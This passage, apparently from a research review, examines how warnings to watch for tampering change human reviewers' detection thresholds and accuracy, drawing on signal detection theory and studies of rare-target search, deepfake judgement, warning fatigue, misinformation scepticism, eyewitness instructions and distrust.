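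*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, though it is hard to doubt that the threshold rises. The shift did not reliably differ between professional searchers and novices.

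A higher threshold is partly a sensible response to how rare tampering is. For a reviewer who has a d′ of 2 for tampering and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best threshold when 1% of answers are tampered is c = ln(99) ÷ 2, or about 2.3. At that threshold the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes overall but catches only one tampered answer in ten. A supervisor who wants the reviewer to catch more has to accept more false alarms, and should tell the reviewer so, because a reviewer who simply tries to be right as often as possible will report almost nothing.

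Feedback helped Robison and colleagues' students, for whom one character in six was a target. When targets were rare, though, Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right made the threshold shift larger, probably because they learned from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rarely targets appeared. Most reviewers never learn whether an answer they passed was tampered with, so laboratory figures may overstate how reluctant reviewers become to report tampering.

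Without feedback, people can even drift the other way. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, which Caruso and colleagues describe, people sorted items one at a time into categories. As one category became rarer, they began to include items they had previously left out of it. A reviewer who sees no real tampering for weeks might similarly start to treat clumsy wording as a trick. In visual search, however, withholding feedback has generally reduced or removed the usual reluctance to report rare targets without reversing it. Spotting tampering involves both searching and sorting, so the direction of the drift is uncertain.

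The frequency of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Tampering takes many forms, from a changed sign to hidden text. Even if one answer in a hundred contains tampering, each form may be ten times rarer, and the reviewer may in effect stop looking for it.

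Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar pattern in email. Participants worked through 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, where 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. According to Kaspersky, a security company, the participants were 33 students. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% result is based on only about 33 attacks. The finding implies that the more attacks an automatic filter stops, the more likely people are to miss the remaining ones, because those become rarer. The finding is about attacks that got through, not how well the students did the clerical work.

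### Deepfakes, rarity and a second task

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, tested rarity and divided attention separately, using the same short, silent videos of faces. Participants judged whether each video was real or a deepfake, a video altered with AI, and learned after each one whether they were right. Each condition had 180 participants. In the divided-attention condition, nine digits appeared one after another on the video, and participants had to count the odd ones.

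| Condition | Fakes caught | Real videos called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the videos fake, no other task | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| One video in five fake | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Half of the videos fake, with digit counting | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |

Rarity made people more reluctant to call a video fake but did not significantly change how well they told fakes from real videos. Counting digits lowered their sensitivity and left their threshold about where it was. A reviewer who has a primary task and rarely sees tampering faces both problems. If the two effects add, giving a sensitivity (d′) of 1.03 and a threshold (c) of 0.48, the reviewer would catch about half of the fakes. Hurrying also makes fakes harder to catch, since people who saw only two seconds of each video caught 65% of them.

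When fakes became rarer, people missed 45% of them instead of 27%. Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because it rose from about 73% to about 78%. One video in five was still fake, far more than most reviewers would see, but the feedback after every video may have made the shift larger than it would be in ordinary work.

This experiment measures how a second task affects the search for manipulation, not the reverse. Josephs and colleagues used the digit counts to exclude people who had neglected the counting. Nobody counted digits without also judging videos, so the results cannot show whether looking for fakes made people count less accurately.

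### Warnings that people stop noticing

Putting a reminder about tampering on every screen might not prevent all this, because reviewers could get used to it, as people do with software security warnings. Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same warnings. Activity in the regions that process vision dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling with further ones. When the researchers repeated the procedure over a five-day working week, attention to the warnings declined but partly recovered between days.

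The same group also ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their own phones. Participants heeded the permission warnings less and less as the weeks passed. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better in the scanner, and people in the field heeded them for longer. The studies measured whether people paid attention to the warnings and heeded them, but not how well they made other judgements at the time.

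Timing matters as well as repetition. Jenkins and colleagues (2016) studied security messages that interrupted another task. The brain responded less to a message that arrived during the task, and people whose response dropped more were more likely to disregard the message. When the message came immediately after the task, activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, was similar to when people had only the message to deal with. In a later online experiment, people heeded a browser warning more often if it appeared at a less busy moment. Jenkins and colleagues concentrated on the response to the message because earlier research had already established that interruptions harm the work they interrupt, and their findings do not quantify that harm.

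A reminder between two answers should therefore work better for the exam reviewer than one that appears halfway through a calculation. If an identical banner appears above every answer, the reviewer will probably stop noticing it within the first few.

### How long one instruction lasts

None of these experiments warned reviewers about tampering once and then tracked the effect over a working day, so any figure for how long they keep searching is an estimate. Half an hour is a reasonable estimate for someone who finds nothing, since the performance of Mackworth's watchers declined after about that long. The range is wide, however. Robison and colleagues' students got worse within nine minutes when they had no feedback, while Gyles and colleagues' participants showed no clear loss of detection in twelve.

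After that, the reviewer will still remember the instruction and would probably report a blatant case. They are more likely to miss subtle cases, because they want stronger evidence before objecting and their attention lapses more often. A night away may restore some of that attention, as it did with security warnings, but over several weeks the instruction probably loses much of its effect if nobody repeats it. Repeating it in the same words may achieve little, since people quickly tune out repeated warnings and urging did little for Mackworth's watchers.

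As reviewers stop looking for tampering, the harm to their primary task probably fades too, because they no longer have to divide their attention between tricks and the chemistry. A study that warned reviewers in the morning and tested their marking in the afternoon could therefore find no harm only because they had stopped following the warning by then. To rule this out, the study would have to include some tampered answers late in the session and check whether reviewers still catch them.

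## How suspicion raises the rejection of honest work

A recent warning can make a reviewer worse at the primary task even when they have attention to spare. A reviewer who expects tricks may reject answers they would have passed before the warning, even though they understand the chemistry just as well.

### Why a warning lowers the threshold

The rule for the best threshold, given earlier, can be shortened to:

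β* = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (R ÷ M)

Here p is the share of answers that are wrong, R is the loss from rejecting a right answer, and M is the loss from passing a wrong one. β* is again the strength of evidence the reviewer should require before objecting.

A warning about tampering raises p by suggesting that more answers are wrong than the reviewer had assumed. It also raises M by suggesting that the supervisor will mind if a trick gets through. Either change lowers β*, so the reviewer objects on less evidence. d′ stays the same because the warning doesn't make a wrong equation easier to recognise.

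Fairly modest changes in a reviewer's beliefs are enough to make them reject more honest work. The suspicious reviewer in the earlier example had a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.79. Those values fit someone who thinks that 69% of the answers are wrong, when in fact half are, and that passing a wrong answer is 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

The facts would rarely justify such a large shift. The next table is based on the assumptions that every tampered answer is wrong, that half of the clean answers are also wrong, and that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

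| Answers tampered with | Wrong answers in total | Best threshold (c) at a d′ of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | −0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 55% | −0.10 |
| 2 in 3 | 83% | −0.80 |

The suspicious reviewer's threshold would be right on these grounds alone only if someone had tampered with about two in three answers. If the supervisor says only that "some" answers may have been altered, the reviewer has to guess which row applies.

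The harm grows when most of the work is sound. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 answers in the earlier case, where only one in ten is wrong, as might happen with a good AI system.

| | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 16 | 143 | 84% | 37% |
| Attention lost | 23 | 204 | 77% | 27% |
| Threshold moved | 4 | 375 | 62% | 20% |
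| Best threshold for this mix (c = 1.10) | 54 | 16 | 93% | 74% |

Four in five of the suspicious reviewer's rejections are now mistakes, so whoever handles the rejected answers may soon stop taking the rejections seriously. The last row shows that even the unwarned reviewer rejects answers too readily for this mix, so a warning moves the threshold further from the best one. The suspicious reviewer's threshold would be best only if passing a wrong answer were about 44 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

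### Warnings about fake news and fake video

Most experiments on this question come from research on news. The participants' main task was to judge whether a story was true, much as a reviewer's is to judge whether an answer is correct. They usually had no other task, so these studies show how warnings change people's readiness to disbelieve but provide little evidence about divided attention.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about using AI tools to invent an illustrated news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art with the same tools, and the third watched no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

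People who had seen the disinformation video called more of the news false. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times those of the group without a video, a difference of roughly four percentage points. The increase was about the same for genuine and invented news. The video group was no better at telling the two apart, with a d′ of 0.14 compared with 0.12 for the group without a video.

The threshold c was −0.22 in the disinformation group and −0.07 in the group without a video, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The analysis that did find an effect treated each person's eight answers as independent, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The study therefore gives only moderate support for a shift in threshold. It also could not have detected much loss of sensitivity, because people could barely do the task to begin with.

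*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) provides stronger evidence. In its first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale.

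The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real video. A warning meant to help people spot fakes should have raised it more for the deepfake, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

The second experiment used only a real video of a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip would have surprised many of them. The warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35%. Suspicion also spread to the facts in the video. When Ternovski and colleagues later asked whether Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, the share who correctly answered "true" was 14 percentage points lower among those who had seen the warning.

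Viewers could reasonably have taken a warning above one clip as a hint about that clip. The same would be true of a banner that appeared above only some exam answers. A general briefing at the start of the day gives less reason to suspect any one answer, so its effect may be smaller.

Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, put the warning in a separate article. In their experiment, 1,305 people in the United States read one of several texts and then rated the credibility of four accurate headlines from 0 to 100. People who had read that misinformation was everywhere rated the headlines as less credible than people who had read about the restoration of a painting. A false article had a similar effect, but a false article followed by a fact-check did not. Since every headline was accurate, the experiment measures how much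 the warning lowered the credibility ratings of accurate headlines but cannot show whether it would also have helped people reject false ones.

One group read a notice explaining that misinformation is only a small part of what people see. They rated the headlines about as highly as the painting group did, and higher than the group that read the warning. A notice that puts the threat in proportion may therefore avoid the warning's harm, though this one did not increase trust in accurate news.

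Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, followed this up with 1,105 people in the United States, using false headlines as well as true ones. Some participants read conventional advice on spotting fake news. Others read advice on recognising trustworthy news, which added that only a very small share of information is misleading. Both kinds of advice came in a general version and one about the war in Ukraine. Participants then marked eight true and eight false statements as true, false or unsure.

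None of the four messages detectably changed people's ratings of true or false statements. Because the conventional advice did no detectable harm, the experiment could not show whether putting the threat in proportion prevents such harm. The experiment could still have missed a small effect. Its results are compatible with a drop of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation in ratings of true statements, which is larger than the effect of the warning about Romney's video, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

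Hameleers and van der Meer also ran analyses that they had not planned in advance. These suggest that the general warning reduced belief in true statements by less than 0.2 points, on a scale from −8 to 8, for someone with average trust in the media. The predicted fall is 1.26 points for someone whose trust is zero. The main result is a better guide than these analyses, and it counts against the idea that every warning makes people reject the truth.

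By contrast, a larger project found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people less likely to hold false beliefs but also more sceptical. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and reported them in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*.

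### The true rate of fakes and the rate people expect

A warning may work partly by raising the number of fakes people expect. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that experience corrects this expectation without feedback. In one experiment, 1,006 people judged 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, presented as transcripts, audio or video. Some participants saw 4 fabricated speeches among the 20, and others saw 16. Nobody learned the proportion or whether their answers were right until the end.

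Participants who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 percentage points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fabricated ones than those who saw 4. They were therefore less likely to call a given speech fake, although the best response to more fakes is to call more speeches fake. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People probably expected a more even mix and spread their verdicts accordingly, so those who saw few fakes called too many real speeches fabricated. A warned exam reviewer who never learns which answers were tampered with could similarly keep rejecting sound answers to match an imagined rate of tampering.

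Another experiment came closer to ordinary work, because nobody asked the participants to look for fakes. Groh and colleagues showed 200 people ten speeches and asked only what came to mind. Some participants saw an obvious deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses change shape, before the speeches, and others saw it afterwards. Seeing the deepfake first raised the share of real speeches that people described as suspicious by 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). That is a large increase, since participants as a whole suspected only about 6% of the real videos with sound. Suspicion of fabricated speeches rose by 7.4 points, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

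The supervisor could instead announce the true rate, which would in principle put reviewers' thresholds close to the right level. The evidence on whether people use such figures is mixed. Van der Meer and colleagues describe one earlier study in which statistics on how little misinformation people consume made it seem more common and influential, and another in which a balanced warning made the threat seem smaller. None of the experiments here varied the announced rate while keeping the items the same, so it is unknown how far an announcement would move reviewers' thresholds.

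### Liars and eyewitnesses

According to Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory*, people normally assume that others are honest and start to consider deception only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency or a tip from a third party. Asking reviewers to watch for tampering is one such prompt.

People judge honest statements more accurately than lies because they tend to believe what they are told, a pattern that Levine, Park and McCornack named the *veracity effect*. A review by Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies on average, which gives an accuracy of 54% when there are equal numbers of each. If suspicion reversed the figures, so that people believed 47% of truths and caught 61% of lies, accuracy would still be 54%. But if only one statement in ten were a lie, the same reversal would lower accuracy from 60% to 48%. An even mix would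 therefore hide the harm, as with the exam answers. Hameleers and van der Meer also cite a 1994 study by Burgoon and colleagues in which prompting suspicion lowered accuracy.

Courts have tried to make jurors more careful about eyewitnesses, who often identify the wrong person. In 2012 New Jersey introduced a long instruction for judges to read aloud, which explains how memory works and lists conditions that make an identification less reliable, such as stress, poor light or a police officer who knows which person in the line-up is the suspect. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) tested it on 335 people who watched a video of a murder trial. In one version the police followed good practice when the witness picked out the defendant, and in the other they broke several of the rules. The judge read either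 the New Jersey instruction or a shorter standard one.

| | Convicted on a weak identification | Convicted on a strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 23% | 26% |
| New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% |

The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions, but it didn't make jurors better at telling the good identification from the bad one. The gap in conviction rates between the two stayed at three percentage points. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the weight given to each kind of error in the formula. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one may welcome it, even though jurors discounted the good evidence along with the bad.

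An older instruction, *Telfaire*, had similar results. In one test that Papailiou and colleagues describe, it cut convictions on strong identifications from 41% to 7%, while convictions on weak ones stayed at 3%. After the warning, jurors barely distinguished strong evidence from weak. In another test, the instruction changed neither scepticism nor sensitivity.

Expert witnesses who explain the weaknesses of memory have mostly made jurors warier as well. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* summarises 12 studies from before 1995. Jurors became more sceptical in 10 of them, but sensitivity improved in only 2 of the 8 studies where it could be checked.

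### Training that improves detection

Some warnings and lessons do improve people's judgment. Pawlenko and colleagues showed 293 students a written murder case (Papailiou and colleagues also describe the experiment). With standard instructions, about 30% voted to convict whether the identification was weak or strong. Students who first went through 24 slides on what makes an identification reliable convicted in 55% of the strong cases and 16% of the weak ones, so the slides did not lower the overall conviction rate.

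Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on AI-generated images. They recruited 1,200 people in the United States and analysed responses from 1,112. Each person judged 15 images, ten of them fake. The table shows three of the lessons, with d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

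| | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written list of common errors | 69% | 83% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Same list with example images | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64% | 84% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

Both lists of errors significantly improved the detection of fakes. The illustrated list, which pointed out errors such as merged hands and a reflection that didn't match the person in front of the mirror, helped most. A game, ten rounds of practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes images brought no significant improvement. Judging by the figures, the illustrated list seems to have both improved people's judgement and made them more willing to call an image fake.

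Geissler and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that none of the lessons made people more sceptical of real images. They had planned to treat a difference of less than five percentage points as negligible. The measured loss for the illustrated list was four points, but the confidence interval ran from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

The loss of accuracy on real images matters more where fakes are rare. Two-thirds of the images in the test were fake. If one in ten had been fake, the same error rates would give an overall accuracy of 82% without a lesson and 79% with the illustrated list. The list raises the number of correct verdicts only if more than about 23% of the images are fake. The lesson made people better at telling fakes from real images, so they could raise their accuracy by requiring stronger evidence before calling an image fake, but they would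 need to know how rare fakes are. Two weeks later, none of the groups that had a lesson detected fakes significantly better than people who had received none.

Examples don't always help this much. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people tried to pick out AI-generated speech. They caught 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly.

A bare announcement can help too. In *The Design of Phishing Studies*, Parsons and colleagues (2015) had 117 people deal with a mixture of genuine emails and phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Only half were told that the study was about phishing. They were significantly better at telling the two kinds apart, so the announcement did more than make them suspicious. An earlier report of the same experiment found that they also took longer to decide, which suggests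 that they examined the emails more closely. Their job was to decide what to do with each email, so checking for phishing was much less of a second task for them than looking for tampering is for the exam reviewer.

### What makes a warning sharpen judgement

A warning can improve sensitivity only if it leads people to use evidence they would otherwise miss. The video about fake news and the label above the political clips mainly told people that fakes exist, while the illustrated list of errors showed them where to look. Knowing that the study was about phishing provided no new clues, but many email users already know to check the sender's address and where a link leads. If truth-default theory is right, they seldom do so without a prompt, and a prompt is enough to make them check. Most people know of no comparable check for a headline and a picture on a survey page.

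The New Jersey instruction's effect is harder to explain, because the instruction gave jurors specific things to look for and they still did not use them. Papailiou and colleagues suggest several reasons. The instruction rarely specified how much stress or how short a glimpse should count against a witness, although many of the differences between the study's two identifications were clear-cut. It also took 15 minutes to read, compared with 5 for the standard one, and the length alone may have made mistaken identification seem more likely. Jurors may also have assumed that a judge who talked for so long about unreliable witnesses had doubts about this one. Pawlenko and colleagues' slides came before the case and apparently from the researchers, so students had less reason to take them as a comment on the witness. Papailiou and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these explanations. If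 the judge's apparent doubts were the cause, a supervisor should teach reviewers the signs of tampering in training and avoid attaching warnings to particular answers.

A clue is useful to the extent that it appears more often in tampered answers than in clean ones. Suppose 1% of answers contain tampering, and overconfident wording appears in 30% of the tampered answers and 25% of the clean ones. Finding such wording raises the chance of tampering from 1% to only 1.2%. A reviewer who treats it as a warning sign will suspect a quarter of the honest work.

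Suppose that half of tampered answers use a value that differs from the one in the question, and that only 1% of clean answers do. Finding a mismatch then raises the chance of tampering from 1% to about 34%. About two out of three such answers would still be honest mistakes, so the reviewer should not accuse anyone on this evidence alone. But a wrong value usually makes the answer wrong whoever put it there, so looking for one also helps with the primary task. Overconfident wording, by contrast, is almost no help in judging whether the chemistry is right.

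## How distrust changes reasoning and confidence

Asking reviewers to watch for tampering could also make them better at the primary task. People who suspect a trick are more likely to consider that the obvious reading is wrong. Such an exam reviewer might notice honest mistakes in the chemistry that they would otherwise miss. That would improve their sensitivity (d′), not just lower their threshold for objecting.

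### Thinking of the opposite

Reading a word usually makes related words easier to recognise, so people identify "transitory" as a real word more quickly after seeing "temporary". Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004), in *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, found that distrust reverses this. People who saw something untrustworthy, such as a shifty-looking face, recognised "transitory" faster after "permanent" than after "temporary". This happened even though the source of the distrust was unrelated to the words and people had no chance to prepare a strategy. The researchers propose that distrust automatically makes people consider what would follow if a message were false.

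An earlier set of experiments used a warning closer to an instruction to watch for tampering. In *Dealing with deceptions that are difficult to detect*, Schul, Burnstein and Bardi (1996) asked people to read eight messages about a person. They warned some readers that one message might be invalid, but gave them no reliable way to tell which. The warned readers took longer to read the messages and form an impression, even though the instructions stressed accuracy equally to everyone. The researchers propose that suspicious readers keep several interpretations in mind, while other readers settle on one.

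Suspicion about motives seems to work in a similar way. People tend to take behaviour at face value. If they read an essay defending a policy, for instance, they assume that the writer supports it, even when they know that someone else chose the writer's side. *Coping with invalid messages by increasing or decreasing processing complexity* (Schul, 2004) describes experiments in which Fein and colleagues gave people reason to suspect that someone had a hidden motive. Suspicious people behaved as though they were considering two explanations, the stated motive and the hidden one. They were slower to draw conclusions about that person's character, but drew strong ones once further information made the other explanations less plausible.

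Considering both possibilities also helps people disregard a statement once they learn that it is false, but the correction is often incomplete. In one experiment Schul reviews, mock jurors ignored discredited testimony when they judged whether the defendant was guilty, but it still affected how aggressive and likeable they thought the defendant was. In another, people learned that one of two unfavourable statements about someone was invalid. If both statements came from the same source, people gave too little weight to the valid one. A reviewer who finds an altered figure in one step of an answer might similarly give too little credit to the sound steps around it.

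These experiments show that suspicious people think more, but they can't show whether those people judge more accurately, because an impression of a stranger has no correct answer. Puzzles do, so they are a better test of accuracy.

### Trying to prove oneself wrong

In a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Most guess "add two each time". They test the guess by writing more series, and the experimenter says whether each one fits the rule. Most people write series that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These also fit the actual rule, which is "any increasing numbers", so the experimenter marks them correct and people become surer of a wrong answer. The series 8, 10, 18 would have exposed the mistake. A test like this, which should fail if the person's guess is right, is a *negative test*.

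Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014), in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, asked members of an Israeli online panel how much they trusted other people, then gave them the puzzle. They analysed the results of 347 people. In the least trusting quarter, 69% tried at least one negative test, compared with 49% in the most trusting quarter. Of all the people who tried a negative test, 17% found the rule, compared with 1% of those who didn't. But the least trusting quarter were not significantly more likely to find the rule than the most trusting quarter.

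People who distrust others may also differ from trusting people in other ways, so the second study randomly assigned 40 students to a distrust group or a trust group. The students looked at an untrustworthy or a trustworthy face, supposedly for a memory test, and did the puzzle while they waited. The researchers excluded two students who had found the trustworthy face deceptive. Of the remaining students, 12 of the 20 in the distrust group tried a negative test, compared with 3 of the 18 in the trust group. Six students in the distrust group and one in the trust group found the rule, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

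The distrustful students were more willing to try to prove their own ideas wrong, but their first ideas were no more original. All 20 in the distrust group began with one of the obvious rules, while four in the trust group began with something else.

A negative test is useful in marking chemistry too. Suppose an answer calculates the pH of hydrochloric acid by taking minus the logarithm of its concentration. A reviewer who tries the formula on ordinary concentrations gets sensible results, 1 for 0.1 moles per litre and 2 for 0.01, and may approve it as a general method. A reviewer who looks for a case that might break it could try 0.00000001 moles per litre. The formula gives a pH of 8, which would make the acid alkaline. (The true figure is just under 7, because water contributes some acidity of its own.)

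The evidence that suspicion reliably produces checks like this is thin. The second study's result on correct solutions comes from seven people, and Wason designed the puzzle so that the obvious first guess would be wrong. Mayo and colleagues expect distrust to help on tasks of that kind but say it may introduce its own biases on others. If suspicion did reliably produce such checks, an instruction to watch for tampering would be worth having even where nobody tampers.

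### The attention check as a warning

Online surveys often include a trap to catch people who are not reading carefully. One standard version asks which sports the person plays, but the instructions above the question tell them to ignore it and type "I read the instructions" into a box. Anyone who reads the instructions learns that a question in this survey may be a trap.

In 2015, Hauser and Schwarz tested whether this lesson affects later answers. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) describes their experiments. In the first, people did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers, if they met the trap before the test rather than after it. For example, if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make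 100? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes. In the second experiment, the trap also improved performance on probability problems.

The experiments resemble the exam reviewer's position in that a hint about trickery changed how well people did a separate task with right and wrong answers. But the trap also prompted people to pay attention, and a reminder to check the units might have had the same effect. People also didn't have to keep looking for traps while they solved the problems, a second task of the kind that slows people down in experiments on monitoring. The result therefore probably shows an instruction to watch for tampering at its most favourable.

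The benefit did not extend to ordinary survey questions. Hauser and colleagues placed the trap before or after questions that people tend to answer with shortcuts, such as choosing the first option listed, agreeing with contradictory statements or giving every item the same rating. They analysed answers from 747 people in one survey and 369 in another, enough to have a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect. Meeting the trap first did not reduce any of the shortcuts. People who met it first were also just as ready to take hints from the wording and layout of the questions, except on a question about how important television was in their leisure time. With a dozen comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. In two studies with 816 people, Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) also found no evidence that attention checks changed answers to a management questionnaire.

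The difference probably arose because people could catch mistakes on the reasoning problems by thinking again. Someone who reconsiders the widget problem can discover that 100 is wrong, but there is no such error to find in a reality television show. Telling reviewers to watch for tampering should therefore help most with answers that look right at first but prove wrong when worked through, and should do little for judgements of style or tone.

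### When the usual method is the best one

Suspicion can also lead people away from a method that works. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2008), in *The value of distrust*, argue that the effect of distrust depends on how unusual the situation is. In two of their experiments, people learned by trial and error to predict an outcome from two clues. The first compared an expected kind of rule, where a higher score on either clue meant a better outcome, with a less expected one, where a higher score on one clue meant a worse outcome. A third experiment used matchstick arithmetic puzzles. Distrust made people more sensitive to patterns they would not normally expect. The researchers' theory also predicts that trusting people will do better when the expected pattern is the true one.

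In *How people cope with uncertainty due to chance or deception*, Schul, Mayo and colleagues (2007) measured how much suspicion harmed people's predictions. Forty-five students predicted whether matchboxes contained a blue or a yellow token. Each box had a coloured sticker, which matched the token about two times in three. Fifteen students drew boxes at random from a bag. The other 30 worked in pairs, where one student filled each box and could mislead the other with the wrong sticker up to a third of the time.

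With random boxes, the best policy is to trust the sticker every time, because it will be wrong on a third of the boxes and going against it will be wrong on two-thirds. Students who were drawing at random followed the sticker on 86% of trials, and five of the 15 followed it on every trial. Students facing a possible deceiver followed it on 70%, and none of the 30 followed it every time. In interviews afterwards, 77% of the second group said they had looked for patterns in what the other person was doing, compared with 7% of the first.

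A later experiment controlled for the possibility that the students filling the boxes had produced patterns worth looking for. Some students believed that a person was trying to deceive them but received the same random sequences as the chance group. They followed the sticker on 72% of trials, while students who knew that the boxes were random followed it on about 79%. Only the belief in a deceiver differed between the groups, so this is very close to comparing warned and unwarned reviewers on clean answers. It is some of the most direct evidence that suspicion alone can make people use a sound method less often.

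The loss of accuracy was small. Across the experiments, people facing a possible deceiver predicted 59% of the tokens correctly, compared with 61% for people facing chance. The deception group would have scored 9 points higher if they had simply followed the sticker. Suspicion also seems to have made the best policy harder to recognise. When the researchers later asked how people would predict if each correct answer were worth $100, 33% of the chance group followed the sticker consistently, compared with 19% of the deception group.

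Keeping suspicious people busy seemed to help them. In the last experiment, some suspicious students had two seconds to make each prediction and did arithmetic while they waited for the next box. They followed the sticker on 77% of trials, compared with 68% for suspicious students who had more time to think (p < 0.06). A second task usually hurts performance on the first, but Schul and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic left people less time to invent theories about their opponent. Rushing is unlikely to help a chemistry reviewer in the same way, because reworking a calculation takes much more effort than following a sticker.

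A typical review is probably more like the matchboxes than like Wason's puzzle. Most of the answers are untampered, and reworking the chemistry exposes a wrong step whether or not it was deliberate. A reviewer who spends the time guessing what a saboteur might do is likely to do less of that reworking. Wason's puzzle is the better comparison for a reviewer who only reads each answer and judges whether it sounds right. Wrong answers from AI systems often do, so this reviewer has much to gain from trying to disprove the first impression.

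Finding real tampering may also affect careful and careless reviewers differently. Schul describes an experiment with Mazursky in which people judged some cars from a list of features and then learned that the information about one feature was false. When they later judged other cars, car owners became quicker, distinguished less between the cars and relied more on the reputation of whoever supplied the information. People without a car, who had started with a simpler approach, changed in the opposite direction. The researchers found the same pattern with computers. Being misled apparently made people doubt whatever method they had been using. An experienced reviewer who discovers tampering might therefore start to judge answers by where they came from, while a novice might start to read them properly.

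### How sure people feel

Better reasoning does not always make people more confident. In the first study by Mayo and colleagues, people who tried a negative test found the rule far more often than people who tried none, but they were less confident in both their first and final guesses. Some doubt was reasonable, since most of them were still wrong, but the people who tried no negative test were wrong 99% of the time. The result does not show that distrust itself lowers confidence, because the researchers asked about confidence only after marking the test series, and a failed test would naturally make someone less sure.

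How sure people feel that someone is lying is an even poorer guide to whether they are right. Schul cites a 1997 review by DePaulo and colleagues that found no relationship between how confident people were in their judgements of honesty and how accurate those judgements were. If spotting tampering works the same way, a supervisor should not give more weight to a report because the reviewer feels certain. But some tampering is much easier to verify than a lie. If a reviewer reports that a value differs from the one in the question, the supervisor can compare the two numbers and ignore how certain the reviewer feels.

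Unreliable impressions of honesty can also affect the main judgement. Ruback and Hopper studied parole officers who predicted whether inmates would complete their parole, first from the file alone and then after an interview. The predictions from the file distinguished inmates who succeeded from those who failed, but the predictions after the interview did not. The later predictions closely followed how honest the officer thought the inmate had been, and the officers made less use of the useful evidence they already had. However, the interview also gave them many other impressions, so the attempt to judge honesty may not have caused the decline.

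None of these findings shows how well calibrated reviewers are on the primary task when they are told to watch for tampering. The Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, can still show when lower confidence would help. This table gives the average score for a reviewer who states the same confidence in every verdict.

| | Says 90% | Says 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.1125 |
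| Right 75% of the time | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

Suppose that the reviewer is right 90% of the time and says so. If a warning lowers their stated confidence to 75% and nothing else changes, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.1125. If tampering really has cut their accuracy to 75%, the same loss of confidence improves the score from 0.21 to 0.1875. The general formula is:

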